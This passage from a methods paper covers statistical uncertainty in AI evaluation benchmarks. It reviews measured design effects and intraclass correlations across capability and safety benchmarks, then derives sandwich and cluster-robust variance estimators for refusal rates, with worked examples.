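Most published measurements of this dependence come from capability tests. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM, and 1.10 times on RACE-H. Squaring these ratios gives estimated design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. DROP has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, and RACE-H has 3,498 reading questions in 1,045 clusters.

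Each of MGSM's 250 maths problems appears in ten languages, so every cluster has exactly ten items and we can solve for the correlation, $\hat\rho = (1.88^2-1)/9 = 0.28$. The 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Translating a problem into nine more languages adds some information, but much less than writing nine new problems. For DROP and RACE-H, the same calculation with the mean cluster size gives about 0.54 and 0.09. Both are probably too high if the clusters vary in size, for the reason given above.

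Qiu's experiment on GSM-Symbolic, described earlier, is closer to a benchmark with templates. If its 100 templates are the whole pool, the two standard deviations, 9.2 and 2.7 points, imply a correlation of a little over 0.5 between problems from the same template.

The highest reported correlation between different questions needs correcting. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions from 118 expert rules for industrial maintenance, about 44 per rule. They report correlations within rules of 0.87 to 0.91 across 30 models, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size near 130. Their other results are inconsistent with these correlations. For a model with 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 would require a standard deviation of about 0.41 in accuracy across rules. That is close to the maximum of 0.43, which a model reaches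 only if it answers every question right on some rules and every question wrong on the rest. The observed standard deviation averages 0.22, and a model's accuracy on a rule is exactly 0% or 100% in only 7.3% of cases.

The paper's confidence intervals are also inconsistent with the reported correlation. Intervals that use the rule as the unit of analysis are 3.2 times as wide as those that use the question, which implies a design effect of about 10, a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The published 0.9 is about what one gets by comparing the variance between rules with the sampling variance of a rule's average, instead of with the variance of a single answer. That ratio measures how reliably 44 questions estimate a model's accuracy on a rule, and it does not belong in the design effect formula. The paper's main warning still holds, because the effective sample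 size is only about a tenth of the number of questions.

Repeated ratings of the same item by one judge can be almost redundant. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models judge whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 150 items from a benchmark called VerifyBench ten times under each of three prompts. The correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Larger models' ratings were no less correlated. For a judge with a correlation of 0.885, doubling the ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

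Zhang and Martinez calculated these correlations separately for correct and incorrect responses. A good judge accepts most correct responses and rejects most incorrect ones, so pooling the two groups would have raised $\rho$ for a reason unrelated to the judge's errors. The remaining correlation means that a judge tends to make the same mistake each time it sees the same item. The judges could not reliably identify the items where this happened, because their own difficulty ratings accounted for at most 35% of the excess variance.

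Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, is at the other extreme. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* computed standard errors clustered by prompt for pairs of models there. The clustered variance was almost the same as the ordinary variance, with a median ratio of 1.000 and a 99th percentile below 1.001. This is very little evidence about $\rho$, because people on the site rarely submit the same prompt twice. Almost every cluster therefore has one member, and a cluster of one has a design effect of 1 whatever the correlation.

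### What is known for safety benchmarks

Few measurements exist for safety evaluations, and most describe repeated use of one prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with a user, using 350 prompts under three conditions. It reports a correlation of 0.171 within prompts. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.15, so the 8,830 responses provide about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers refusals of biological research prompts, reports a correlation of only 0.022.

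The sycophancy figure probably understates the correlation for a single model. Each cluster mixes responses from eight models, with and without protective instructions, and these responses differ a great deal. For Gemini 2.5 models, the mean severity score was 2.64 without the instructions and 1.83 over all conditions. Such differences increase the variance within each prompt, which lowers $\rho$. If an evaluator ran one model several times under one condition, these differences would be absent and the responses to each prompt would probably agree more.

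These are the main measured values, with the figures from *DiagnosticIQ* in both versions:

| Data | Cluster | Mean cluster size | $\rho$ | Design effect | Observations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (Miller) | Passage | 16.4 | about 0.54 | 9.3 | 9,622 | 1,034 |
| MGSM (Miller) | Problem in ten languages | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 2,500 | 707 |
| RACE-H (Miller) | Passage | 3.3 | about 0.09 | 1.2 | 3,498 | 2,891 |
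| Maintenance questions, as reported (De Silva and colleagues) | Rule | 44 | 0.87–0.91 | about 40 | 5,180 | about 130 |
| The same, from the interval widths | Rule | 44 | about 0.2 | about 10 | 5,180 | about 500 |
| Judge ratings on VerifyBench (Zhang and Martinez) | Rated item | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.3 | 1,500 per judge and prompt | 160–270 |
| Naming of individuals (*Who Gets Named*) | Prompt | 20 | 0.258 | 5.90 | 2,400 | 407 |
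| Sycophancy (*The Granularity Gap*) | Prompt | 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | 8,830 | 1,716 |

None of these rows gives the correlation between different harmful prompts from one template or one set of paraphrases, which is the value a safety benchmark most often needs. Published estimates are very hard to find. Using a value from another benchmark is risky because $\rho$ depends on both the model and the items. For example, a model with one specific weakness may fail on a whole family of prompts, while there is no variation to correlate if a model refuses everything.

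Until someone measures the correlation within clusters, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If the 440 tasks in *AgentHarm* form 110 clusters of four, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of 338, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 176. The standard error for a population of behaviours would be 14% to 58% larger than the binomial one. Anyone with a model's item-level results can replace this range with an estimate in a few lines of code.

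### Redundancy across models

The largest study of how safety items relate to one another measures something else. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published an analysis, with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, of eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 language models. Each model gave one response per item. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It describes the probability that model $i$ gives the safe or otherwise desired response to item $j$ as

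$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models of higher and lower ability.

The benchmarks overlap heavily in what they measure. The models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain 77% of the variance in ability between models, and a single factor explains 47%. An algorithm that picks each item based on the model's earlier answers can estimate the full score on several benchmarks from about ten items. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and an over-refusal benchmark, the error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. The advantage fades in longer tests, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better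 on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a separate study, also found that such adaptive tests work on safety benchmarks with very different content.

The correlations in these studies are measured across models, so they don't show that HarmBench has an effective sample size of ten. Suppose half of all models refuse 90% of harmful prompts and the other half refuse 30%, and all the prompts are equally difficult. Across models, the results on any two prompts have a correlation of 0.375, because a model that refuses one is probably from the strict half and so is likely to refuse the other. For any single model, though, the results are independent, so its binomial standard error is correct. The 0.375 is an intraclass correlation with models as the clusters, so it matters when estimating the average refusal rate of a population of models,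 but not the rate of one model.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose every model refuses all the prompts from half of the templates and 80% of the prompts from the rest, as in the earlier example. Across models, the results on two given prompts are uncorrelated, because each prompt has the same refusal probability for every model. But over repeated draws of templates, one model's results on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.11.

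In the item response model, the labels of one model are independent given its ability and the items, which corresponds to the fixed-set rate. Sampling dependence arises when a new benchmark would have new templates, because the new difficulties $b_j$ would be correlated within each template. The formula has no term for this correlation.

A short test can work so well because its designers have already calibrated the items on many other models. It predicts a model's score on the full benchmark, so it also has that score's sampling error. The study used 296 HarmBench items. If those items were independent and the refusal rate were 50%, the full score would have a standard error of 2.9 points as an estimate of the population rate. A ten-item test that reproduced the full score perfectly would have the same standard error. Both errors would be larger if the 296 items came in families.

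## M-estimators and the sandwich variance

The design effect corrects the binomial standard error of a plain average. Evaluators also report counts, differences between groups of prompts and regression coefficients, none of which has a binomial standard error. M-estimation gives one variance formula for all of them. The derivation below assumes independent items, and clustering invalidates only one step.

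### Estimates that solve an equation

An M-estimator is an estimate $\hat\theta$ that solves an estimating equation,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(Y_i,\hat\theta)=0,$$

where $Y_i$ is the data for item $i$ and $\psi$ is a known function, the same for every item. If $\theta$ has several components, $\psi$ has equally many. The M stands for "maximum likelihood type".

The mean is the simplest case. With $\psi = Y-\theta$, the deviations from $\hat\theta$ must sum to zero, which happens only when $\hat\theta$ is the sample mean. Least squares chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the sum of squared residuals. If $u_i$ lists the features of item $i$, such as its language or length, setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum u_i(Y_i-u_i^{T}\beta)=0$.

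Maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ that makes the data most probable under an assumed distribution $f$, so $\psi$ is the derivative of $\log f$. For a label that is 1 with probability $p$, this derivative is $(Y-p)/(p(1-p))$. The denominator is the same for every item, so the solution is again the average label. Stefanski and Boos (2001) point out in *The Calculus of M-Estimation* that many different $\psi$ functions lead to the same estimator, and rescaling $\psi$ in this way does not change the variance either.

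M-estimation also covers rates whose denominator varies, such as those Inspect computes after excluding unscored responses. Let $S_i$ be 1 if the judge scored item $i$ and 0 if not. The estimating equation with $\psi=S(Y-\theta)$ then gives the rate among the scored items.

Peter Huber introduced M-estimators in 1964 and published the first general results on their large-sample behaviour in 1967. White's *A Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator and a Direct Test for Heteroskedasticity* (1980) gave economists a version for least squares that stays valid when the variance differs between observations in an unknown way. Friedhelm Eicker had worked on the same problem in the 1960s, so software and papers use the names Huber–White, Eicker–Huber–White and "robust" for essentially the same formula. Stefanski and Boos (2002) turned the theory into a routine in which the analyst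 writes down $\psi$, computes two matrices and multiplies.

### From the equation to the variance

Let $\theta_0$ be the value that solves the equation in the population, so that $\mathbb{E}[\psi(Y,\theta_0)]=0$. This is the estimand. Write $G_n(\theta)$ for the average of $\psi(Y_i,\theta)$ over the $n$ items. The estimate makes this average zero, and a first-order Taylor expansion around $\theta_0$ gives

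$$0=G_n(\hat\theta)\approx G_n(\theta_0)+G_n'(\theta_0)\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0).$$

Solving for the error of the estimate,

$$\hat\theta-\theta_0\approx\big[-G_n'(\theta_0)\big]^{-1}G_n(\theta_0).$$

The slope $-G_n'(\theta_0)$ is an average over items, so by the law of large numbers it settles down to a fixed value,

$$A=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{\partial\psi(Y,\theta_0)}{\partial\theta^{T}}\Big].$$

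The other factor, $G_n(\theta_0)$, is an average of $n$ terms with mean zero and variance

$$B=\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(Y,\theta_0)\,\psi(Y,\theta_0)^{T}\big].$$

If the terms are independent, their variances add, so the average has variance $B/n$, and the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ gives the variance of the estimate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{A^{-1}B\,(A^{-1})^{T}}{n}.$$

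Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because $B$, the "meat", lies between two slices of "bread".

$B$ measures how much the terms of the equation vary from item to item. Because of this variation, the sum at the true value is not exactly zero in any one sample, so the estimate must differ from the true value to make the sum zero. $A$ measures how quickly the average of $\psi$ changes with $\theta$. The faster it changes, the smaller this difference needs to be, and the more precise the estimate is.

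Both matrices involve the unknown $\theta_0$ and averages over the population. The plug-in estimator replaces $\theta_0$ with $\hat\theta$ and the population averages with sample averages:

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[-\frac{\partial\psi(Y_i,\hat\theta)}{\partial\theta^{T}}\Big],\qquad \hat B=\frac1n\sum_i\psi(Y_i,\hat\theta)\,\psi(Y_i,\hat\theta)^{T}.$$

The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of $\hat A^{-1}\hat B(\hat A^{-1})^{T}/n$. These are the ingredients for the estimates in this section, with $e$ for the residual of the least squares fit and $\pi$ for the probability that a logistic regression assigns to an item:

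| Estimate | $\psi$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $Y-\theta$ | $1$ | $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ |
| Rate, by maximum likelihood | $(Y-p)/(p(1-p))$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ |
| Rate among scored items | $S(Y-\theta)$ | $\Pr(S=1)$ | $\Pr(S=1)\,\theta(1-\theta)$ |
| Least squares | $u(Y-u^{T}\beta)$ | $\mathbb{E}[uu^{T}]$ | $\mathbb{E}[e^2uu^{T}]$ |
| Logistic regression | $u(Y-\pi)$ | $\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)uu^{T}]$ | $\mathbb{E}[(Y-\pi)^2uu^{T}]$ |

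Independence matters only in the step from $B$ to $B/n$. If two items share a template, the product of their $\psi$ terms does not average to zero, but $B/n$ omits it. The clustered sandwich includes these products by summing the $\psi$ terms within each cluster and then squaring the sums, and it uses the same $A$.

### When the approximation holds

Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, list the conditions that apply when draws are independent and come from one population. The equation must have exactly one solution in the population, and that solution must lie strictly inside the range of possible values. Near the solution, $\psi$ must be smooth and have slightly more than a finite variance, and $A$ must be invertible.

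A safety rate meets nearly all of these conditions automatically, because its labels are bounded and its $\psi$ is linear in the rate. The exception is a true rate of exactly 0 or 1, which is on the boundary of the parameter space. $B$ is then zero, so the estimate has no sampling variation and the normal approximation does not apply.

Regressions can fail in more ways. If two features always occur together, $A$ has no inverse. If a model refuses every prompt that has a certain feature, the logistic coefficient for that feature grows without limit, so the equation has no finite solution. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Variance Estimation for Weighted Average Treatment Effects* that the sandwich variance can be hugely inflated, or impossible to compute, when features are nearly redundant, samples are small or the groups being compared hardly overlap.

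The plug-in $\hat A$ doesn't work for a median, because the median's $\psi$ is a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Stefanski and Boos instead average $\psi$ over the population first and then take the derivative. $A$ is then the density of the data at the median, which the analyst has to estimate separately.

Their derivation also assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as $n$ grows. A regression with a separate coefficient for every template violates this assumption if the benchmark grows by adding templates. Lee and Li (2026), in *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials*, prove that linear models and models for the logarithm of the mean can avoid the resulting problems. Their proof does not cover logistic regression, the usual choice for refusals.

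The sandwich variance assumes that items are drawn at random from a population. Gao and Ding show that if the regressors are held fixed instead, the sandwich is too large whenever the model is wrong. The excess comes from squaring each term's expected value given the regressors. The same reasoning applies to a rate on a fixed set of items. If item $i$ shows the outcome with probability $x_i$, the expected value of $Y_i-p$ is $x_i-p$, and the average of its square is $\operatorname{Var}(x)$. The sandwich includes this term, which is correct when the rate is meant to cover new prompts from the population but makes the variance too large when the rate covers only the prompts in the set.

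### Why a robust error changes nothing for a safety rate

For a safety rate, $\psi=Y-p$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-1$, so $A=1$. The mean of $(Y-p)^2$ is the variance of a single label, so $B=p(1-p)$. The sandwich variance is $p(1-p)/n$, the binomial formula.

The plug-in version agrees exactly as well. A share $\hat p$ of the labels are 1 and contribute $(1-\hat p)^2$ each, and the rest contribute $\hat p^2$, so

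$$\hat B=\hat p(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat p)\hat p^2=\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

If a model complies with 36 of 300 harmful prompts, both methods give a standard error of 1.88 percentage points. For the rate among scored items, the sandwich variance is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ divided by the number of scored items. This justifies the common practice of dropping unscored responses from $n$, but not treating them as missing at random.

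So an evaluator who asks statistical software for a "robust" standard error of a refusal rate gets the binomial standard error. The small-sample versions that many packages offer multiply it by at most $n/(n-1)$, an increase of 0.3% with 300 items. For the 335 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts, the robust standard error is still 1.49 percentage points, compared with 2.06 after accounting for the illustrative correlation within categories.

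The sandwich variance protects against a wrong assumption about the variance of an observation, but a 0/1 label with mean $p$ always has variance $p(1-p)$, even if some prompts are much harder than others. Apart from the normal approximation, the binomial calculation can go wrong only if the labels are not independent, and the unclustered sandwich also assumes independence. The word "robust" in "robust standard errors" therefore adds information about a safety rate only if the report also names a cluster variable.

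### Where the sandwich and the usual formula differ

For counts, the sandwich standard error can differ from the model-based one. Suppose an evaluator counts the harmful actions an agent takes in each of 200 tasks and finds a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2, because a few tasks produce many such actions. A Poisson model assumes that the variance equals the mean, so its standard error is $\sqrt{0.5/200}=0.05$. The Poisson $\psi$ is $(Y-\lambda)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the mean, which gives $A=1/0.5=2$ and $B=2/0.5^2=8$. The sandwich variance is $8/2^2/200=0.01$, so the estimated mean is still 0.5 but its standard error is 0.10, twice the Poisson value.

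Stefanski and Boos explain that when the assumed distribution is right, maximum likelihood has $A=B$, and the sandwich reduces to $A^{-1}/n$, the variance that software normally reports. The two matrices generally differ when the distribution is wrong, and then only the full sandwich is valid. However, the usual variance estimate is generally more precise than the sandwich if the model is right.

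Least squares can need the sandwich variance even with 0/1 labels. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 500 plain requests and to 30 of 100 requests framed as role-play. Regressing the label on an indicator for role-play gives the difference between the rates, 28 points. The usual least squares formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but it assumes one variance for all labels, and here the variance is 0.02 for plain requests and 0.21 for role-play. White's sandwich estimator gives 4.6 points, the same as the introductory textbook formula, which adds $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ for the two groups and takes the square root.

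Logistic regression has no such problem with unequal variances, since it derives the variance from the fitted probability. It models the probability of refusal as

$$\pi(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u^{T}\beta}}.$$

Let $r(u)$ be the true refusal rate among prompts with features $u$. From the entries in the table, a few lines of algebra give

$$B-A=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,uu^{T}\big].$$

If the model is right, $r=\pi$ for every $u$ and the difference vanishes. With a single yes/no feature, such as role-play, the model can exactly match the refusal rates with and without it, so the model cannot be wrong and the robust standard error equals the usual one.

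When a predictor has more than two levels, a logistic regression with a single slope can be wrong. Suppose harmful prompts come with no context, one plausible sentence of context or a long story, coded as −1, 0 and 1, with 200 prompts at each level. In this invented case, an AI model refuses 90%, 60% and 90% of them respectively, and the last rate is high because the long stories look like jailbreaks. Logistic regression fits a slope of zero and a refusal probability of 80% at every level. For the slope, $A$ is 0.107 and $B$ is 0.067. The usual standard error is 0.125 and the sandwich standard error is 0.099, which is 21% smaller. If the refusal rates were 70%, 100% and 70% instead, the fit would be the same but the sandwich standard error would be 17% larger than the usual one. A robust standard error is therefore not always the more cautious choice.

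### Robust to a wrong variance, to outliers or to dependence

The word "robust" causes confusion because statisticians use it for several unrelated kinds of protection. A robust standard error leaves the estimate unchanged and corrects its variance when the assumed variance is wrong.

Robustness to outliers requires an estimate other than the mean. Huber's 1964 work includes a $\psi$ that equals the deviation $Y-\theta$ when it is small and stops growing once the deviation reaches a chosen limit $k$. If nine of ten agent tasks each cause 1 unit of simulated damage and the tenth causes 101, the mean is 11. Huber's estimate with $k=1$ solves $9(1-\theta)+1=0$ and is 1.11. In a safety evaluation the tenth task is probably the one that matters most, so an evaluator would rarely want to limit its influence. Outliers are hardly a concern for a refusal rate, because every label is 0 or 1.

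The variance estimate becomes robust to dependence only if we change how $B$ sums its terms. Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced the version for independent clusters in 1986. Software often offers it as a separate option from the ordinary robust one, so an evaluator can easily select the ordinary option and wrongly believe that the error bar accounts for shared templates.

### Freedman's objection

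The statistician David Freedman argued in 2006 that a correct variance is of little use if the estimate is meaningless. His article, reprinted as *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), takes 0/1 outcomes as its main case. If a model is nearly right, he argues, its usual standard errors are nearly right too and the sandwich hardly helps. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameters are then probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". The sandwich also does not account for bias, which may be large.

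The objection is very hard to answer for logistic regression with independent labels. Peng Ding writes in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) that robust standard errors are useful when a model has the right mean but is wrong in some other way, and are unlikely to help when the mean is wrong. Models of counts often have the right mean and the wrong variance, as in the Poisson example. This can't happen with independent 0/1 labels, because their mean determines their variance. So if the sandwich variance differs from the usual formula in a large sample, the logistic model's refusal probabilities are wrong.

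Freedman's objection does not apply to a plain safety rate, because he makes an exception for descriptive statistics. The rate estimates a share of a population of prompts, and that share is defined without a statistical model. Clustering also separates two errors that his argument ties together, a wrong standard error and a wrong estimate. The mean can be exactly right while the usual standard error is several times too small, because the mistake is in the independence assumption. His warning about bias still applies to judge errors and unrepresentative prompts.

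The objection applies fully to regression coefficients. In the example with three levels of context, the slope is zero with a correct standard error of 0.099. Someone reading only the regression output would conclude that context makes no difference, although it changes the refusal rate by 30 points. Li and colleagues use the term "pseudo-truth" for the value that such an estimate approaches.

Buja and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations I*, accept that the regression model is wrong and reinterpret the slope as the best straight-line fit to whatever relationship exists in the data. They note that the slope then depends on how the features are distributed. Benchmark developers choose that distribution. In the example, the slope would be −1.79 if the long stories were left out and +1.79 if the prompts without context were left out. In both cases the line would fit perfectly and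 the standard error formula would be correct. The slope summarises the mix of prompts in one benchmark, and another developer's benchmark could give the opposite sign for the same AI model.

Randomisation helps, but it doesn't make every regression estimate reliable. Suppose a developer randomly assigns one of two system prompts to each item and fits a logistic regression that includes other prompt features. Freedman (2008) showed in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* that the usual estimates from such a model can be inconsistent, meaning that they may approach the wrong value as the developer collects more data. The simple difference between the two refusal rates does not have this problem.

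Some regressions estimate a meaningful effect even when the model is wrong. Lee and Li prove this for certain trials that randomise whole clusters over time. Only some of these designs require the model to describe correctly how the treatment effect varies over time, and the rest of the model can be wrong in all of them. Gao and Ding have similar results for linear regression in randomised experiments and argue that analysts must establish what a parameter means before using it for inference. The standard error still needs checking, because they find that the usual robust standard error is too small in one popular method, which lets the treatment effect vary with the other features, if those features are a random sample.

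King and Roberts (2014) suggest a more constructive use of the sandwich, which is to treat a gap between robust and usual standard errors as a sign that the model is wrong and needs fixing. The idea goes back to the test in White's paper. The 21% gap in the example would be such a sign. But the formula for $B-A$ shows that the check can miss serious errors, because the factor $1-2\pi$ is zero when the fitted probability is one half. If the model refused 65%, 20% and 65% of the prompts at the three levels, the fitted probability would be 50% throughout and the two standard errors would agree, even though the regression would be just as misleading. For a plain rate the two always agree, so the check is useless.

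Andrew Gelman, in *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), prefers to model clustering and unequal variances directly, so he does not need robust standard errors. This requires a trustworthy model. When a feature has only a few levels, an evaluator can skip the regression and report the refusal rate at each level. The three rates in the example, 90%, 60% and 90%, show the pattern that the slope hides, and each can be interpreted without a model.

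## The clustered sandwich for a safety rate

The clustered sandwich treats only whole clusters as independent. It works for clusters of any size and doesn't require an estimate of the intraclass correlation.

### Sum first, then square

Let $\psi_{ic}$ be the term of the estimating equation for item $i$ in cluster $c$, and let $U_c=\sum_i\psi_{ic}$ be the total for the cluster. The average of the terms over all $n$ items is $\frac1n\sum_c U_c$. As before, the error of the estimate is approximately $A^{-1}$ times this average. If the clusters are independent, the variances of their totals add up, so

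$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx A^{-1}\Big[\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\mathbb{E}\big(U_cU_c^{T}\big)\Big](A^{-1})^{T}.$$

To estimate this variance, we replace the unknown parameter with its estimate and each expected square with the observed one.

For a safety rate, write $s_{ic}$ for the label of item $i$ in cluster $c$, 1 if it shows the outcome and 0 if not. Then $\psi_{ic}=s_{ic}-p$ and $A=1$, which gives

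$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_i(s_{ic}-\hat p)\Big)^2.$$

Multiplying out the square shows the difference from the binomial formula. Each residual $s_{ic}-\hat p$ is multiplied by itself and by every other residual in its cluster:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat p)=\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i\neq j}(s_{ic}-\hat p)(s_{jc}-\hat p).$$

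The first part is the binomial variance. The second part estimates the covariances that the binomial formula sets to zero. Only pairs of items from the same cluster contribute to it, with a positive product if their labels match and a negative product if they differ.

Miller recommends this formula for language model evaluations whose questions come in groups, and derives it from an intercept-only regression, where the residuals are deviations from the mean score. Miller's version divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the first part, which makes little difference. A cluster whose labels all agree counts as one observation. When labels within a cluster are uncorrelated, the products average about zero and the binomial formula is right. Miller also suggests reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions, and argues that the Llama 3 report's intervals were probably too narrow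 for reading tests, where several questions share a passage.

### Twenty templates by hand

Suppose a benchmark has 20 templates with 10 harmful prompts each, and the model answers every prompt once. Two templates produce 8 failures (harmful answers) each, one produces 4, four produce 1 each, and thirteen produce none. That makes 24 failures in 200 prompts, a rate of 12%.

At that rate, a template of ten prompts would have 1.2 failures on average. The sum of its residuals is therefore its number of failures minus 1.2:

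| Failures in template | Number of templates | Cluster total | Squared | Squared × number of templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 46.24 | 92.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 13 | −1.2 | 1.44 | 18.72 |

The last column adds up to 119.2. Dividing by $200^2$ gives a variance of 0.00298 and a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. The binomial standard error is $\sqrt{0.12\times0.88/200}$, or 2.3 points. Accounting for clustering widens the 95% interval from 7.5–16.5% to 1.3–22.7%. The binomial interval excludes a true rate of 5%, but the clustered interval includes it, so the data don't justify ruling it out.

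The ratio of the two variances gives an estimated design effect of 5.6, so the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. The earlier analysis-of-variance estimator gives an intraclass correlation of 0.53 and a design effect of 5.8. The two design effects nearly agree because every template has ten prompts.

With equal clusters, the variance also simplifies to $\sum_c(p_c-\hat p)^2/C^2$, where $p_c is now the observed failure rate of template $c$ and $C$ is the number of templates. This is the ordinary squared standard error of the mean of the 20 template rates, except that it uses $C$ instead of $C-1$. The number of prompts per template does not appear in this formula and matters only because more prompts make each template rate less noisy. Adding unlimited prompts to the same 20 templates would reduce the standard error only from 5.5 points to about 5.2, while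 writing 20 more templates of the same kind would reduce it to about 3.9.

The binomial formula depends only on the total number of failures, so it gives the same standard error for this data set as for one in which the 24 failures are spread out. If sixteen templates had one failure each and four had two, the rate would still be 12% and the binomial standard error still 2.3 points, but the clustered standard error would be 0.9 points. Clustering can therefore lower a standard error. Independent labels would almost never be this even, so it would suggest deliberate balancing within templates, as in the *BanglaBBQ* items described earlier.

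### What the formula assumes

The clustered sandwich makes no assumption about correlation within a cluster. Ten prompts in a cluster form 45 pairs, and each pair can have its own correlation. The correlation between labels can also vary across templates, from strong to none. The design effect formula instead uses a single correlation $\rho$ for all pairs. Hansen and Lee (2019), in *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples*, prove that the clustered sandwich works in large samples with unrestricted dependence inside clusters.

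The clusters must be independent of one another, and the evaluator must know which item belongs to which cluster. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, calls independence between clusters crucial, because the method is invalid without it even in large samples. Two templates that use the same jailbreak trick could violate this assumption. If the trick works on a model in one template, it would probably work in the other, and the formula would leave out the products between the two templates.

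The method also needs many clusters. Each squared total estimates the variance of a cluster total from a single observation, so it is very imprecise and becomes useful only when averaged with many others. If one cluster contains every item, the formula gives a variance of zero, because the residuals sum to zero over the whole data set. MacKinnon notes that the number of clusters matters far more than the number of observations.

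The example has only 20 templates, and the two worst contribute 78% of the sum of squares. If one of them had produced no failures, the rate would be 8% and the clustered standard error 4.2 points. Software usually multiplies the variance by $C/(C-1)$, which raises the standard error here from 5.5 points to 5.6. Small samples need further corrections, which a later section covers.

Finally, no single cluster may dominate the data. In the earlier benchmark, one template supplies 80 of the 100 prompts. If the model fails either on all 80 or on none, the overall rate depends mostly on one event. Making the benchmark ten times larger in the same proportions would not help, because 80% of it would still depend on that event. Hansen and Lee use a similar argument to show why each cluster's share of the data must shrink towards zero as the data set grows. For the normal approximation, they add that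 the square of the largest cluster size must become small relative to $n$. These conditions describe a growing data set, so they provide no cut-off for a benchmark of fixed size. As a rough guide, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) suggests that 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations each should give good results, unless something other than cluster size causes trouble.

A large number of clusters can also be misleading if most of them are tiny. Suppose a benchmark has 100 unrelated prompts and ten sets of ten near-copies, and the model responds the same way to every copy in a set. The benchmark has 200 prompts in 110 clusters, but its effective sample size is only 36, because the ten large sets account for most of the variance. Hansen and Lee give a general version of this example, in which precision improves more slowly than the number of clusters would suggest.

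### Liang and Zeger's estimating equations

The formula comes from medical statistics. *Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models* (Liang and Zeger, 1986) deals with studies that measure the same people repeatedly. In one example, researchers record the severity of children's respiratory disease every three months for 18 months. Each child is a cluster. The researchers want to know how severity depends on features such as age or family income, and they treat the correlation between a child's measurements as a nuisance.

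Their first proposal is to fit an ordinary regression as if all measurements were independent, then compute its variance from the totals for each person. A safety rate is the simplest case, a logistic regression with only an intercept. Solving its estimating equation gives the ordinary rate $\hat p$. The sandwich variance on the log-odds scale is $\sum_cU_c^2/(n\hat p(1-\hat p))^2$, where $U_c$ is the sum of the residuals in cluster $c$. Converting from log-odds back to a rate multiplies this by $(\hat p(1-\hat p))^2$, which gives Miller's formula, $\sum_cU_c^2/n^2$.

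An interval computed in log-odds and then converted back to a rate is asymmetric around the estimated rate. For the 20 templates it runs from 4.7% to 27.3%, while the usual interval, which uses the same variance estimate, runs from 1.3% to 22.7%. The log-odds interval can't go below 0 or above 1, but the difference between the two intervals shows how rough the normal approximation is with 20 templates.

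MacKinnon traces the idea slightly further back, to a 1984 book by White that covers clusters of equal size. The method is now routine in economics, and MacKinnon found that about half of the papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2021 and 2025 mention clustered standard errors.

Liang and Zeger's second proposal is the generalized estimating equation, usually shortened to GEE. It uses a guess about the correlation within clusters to make regression estimates more precise. The analyst solves

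$$\sum_c D_c^{T}V_c^{-1}(Y_c-\mu_c)=0,$$

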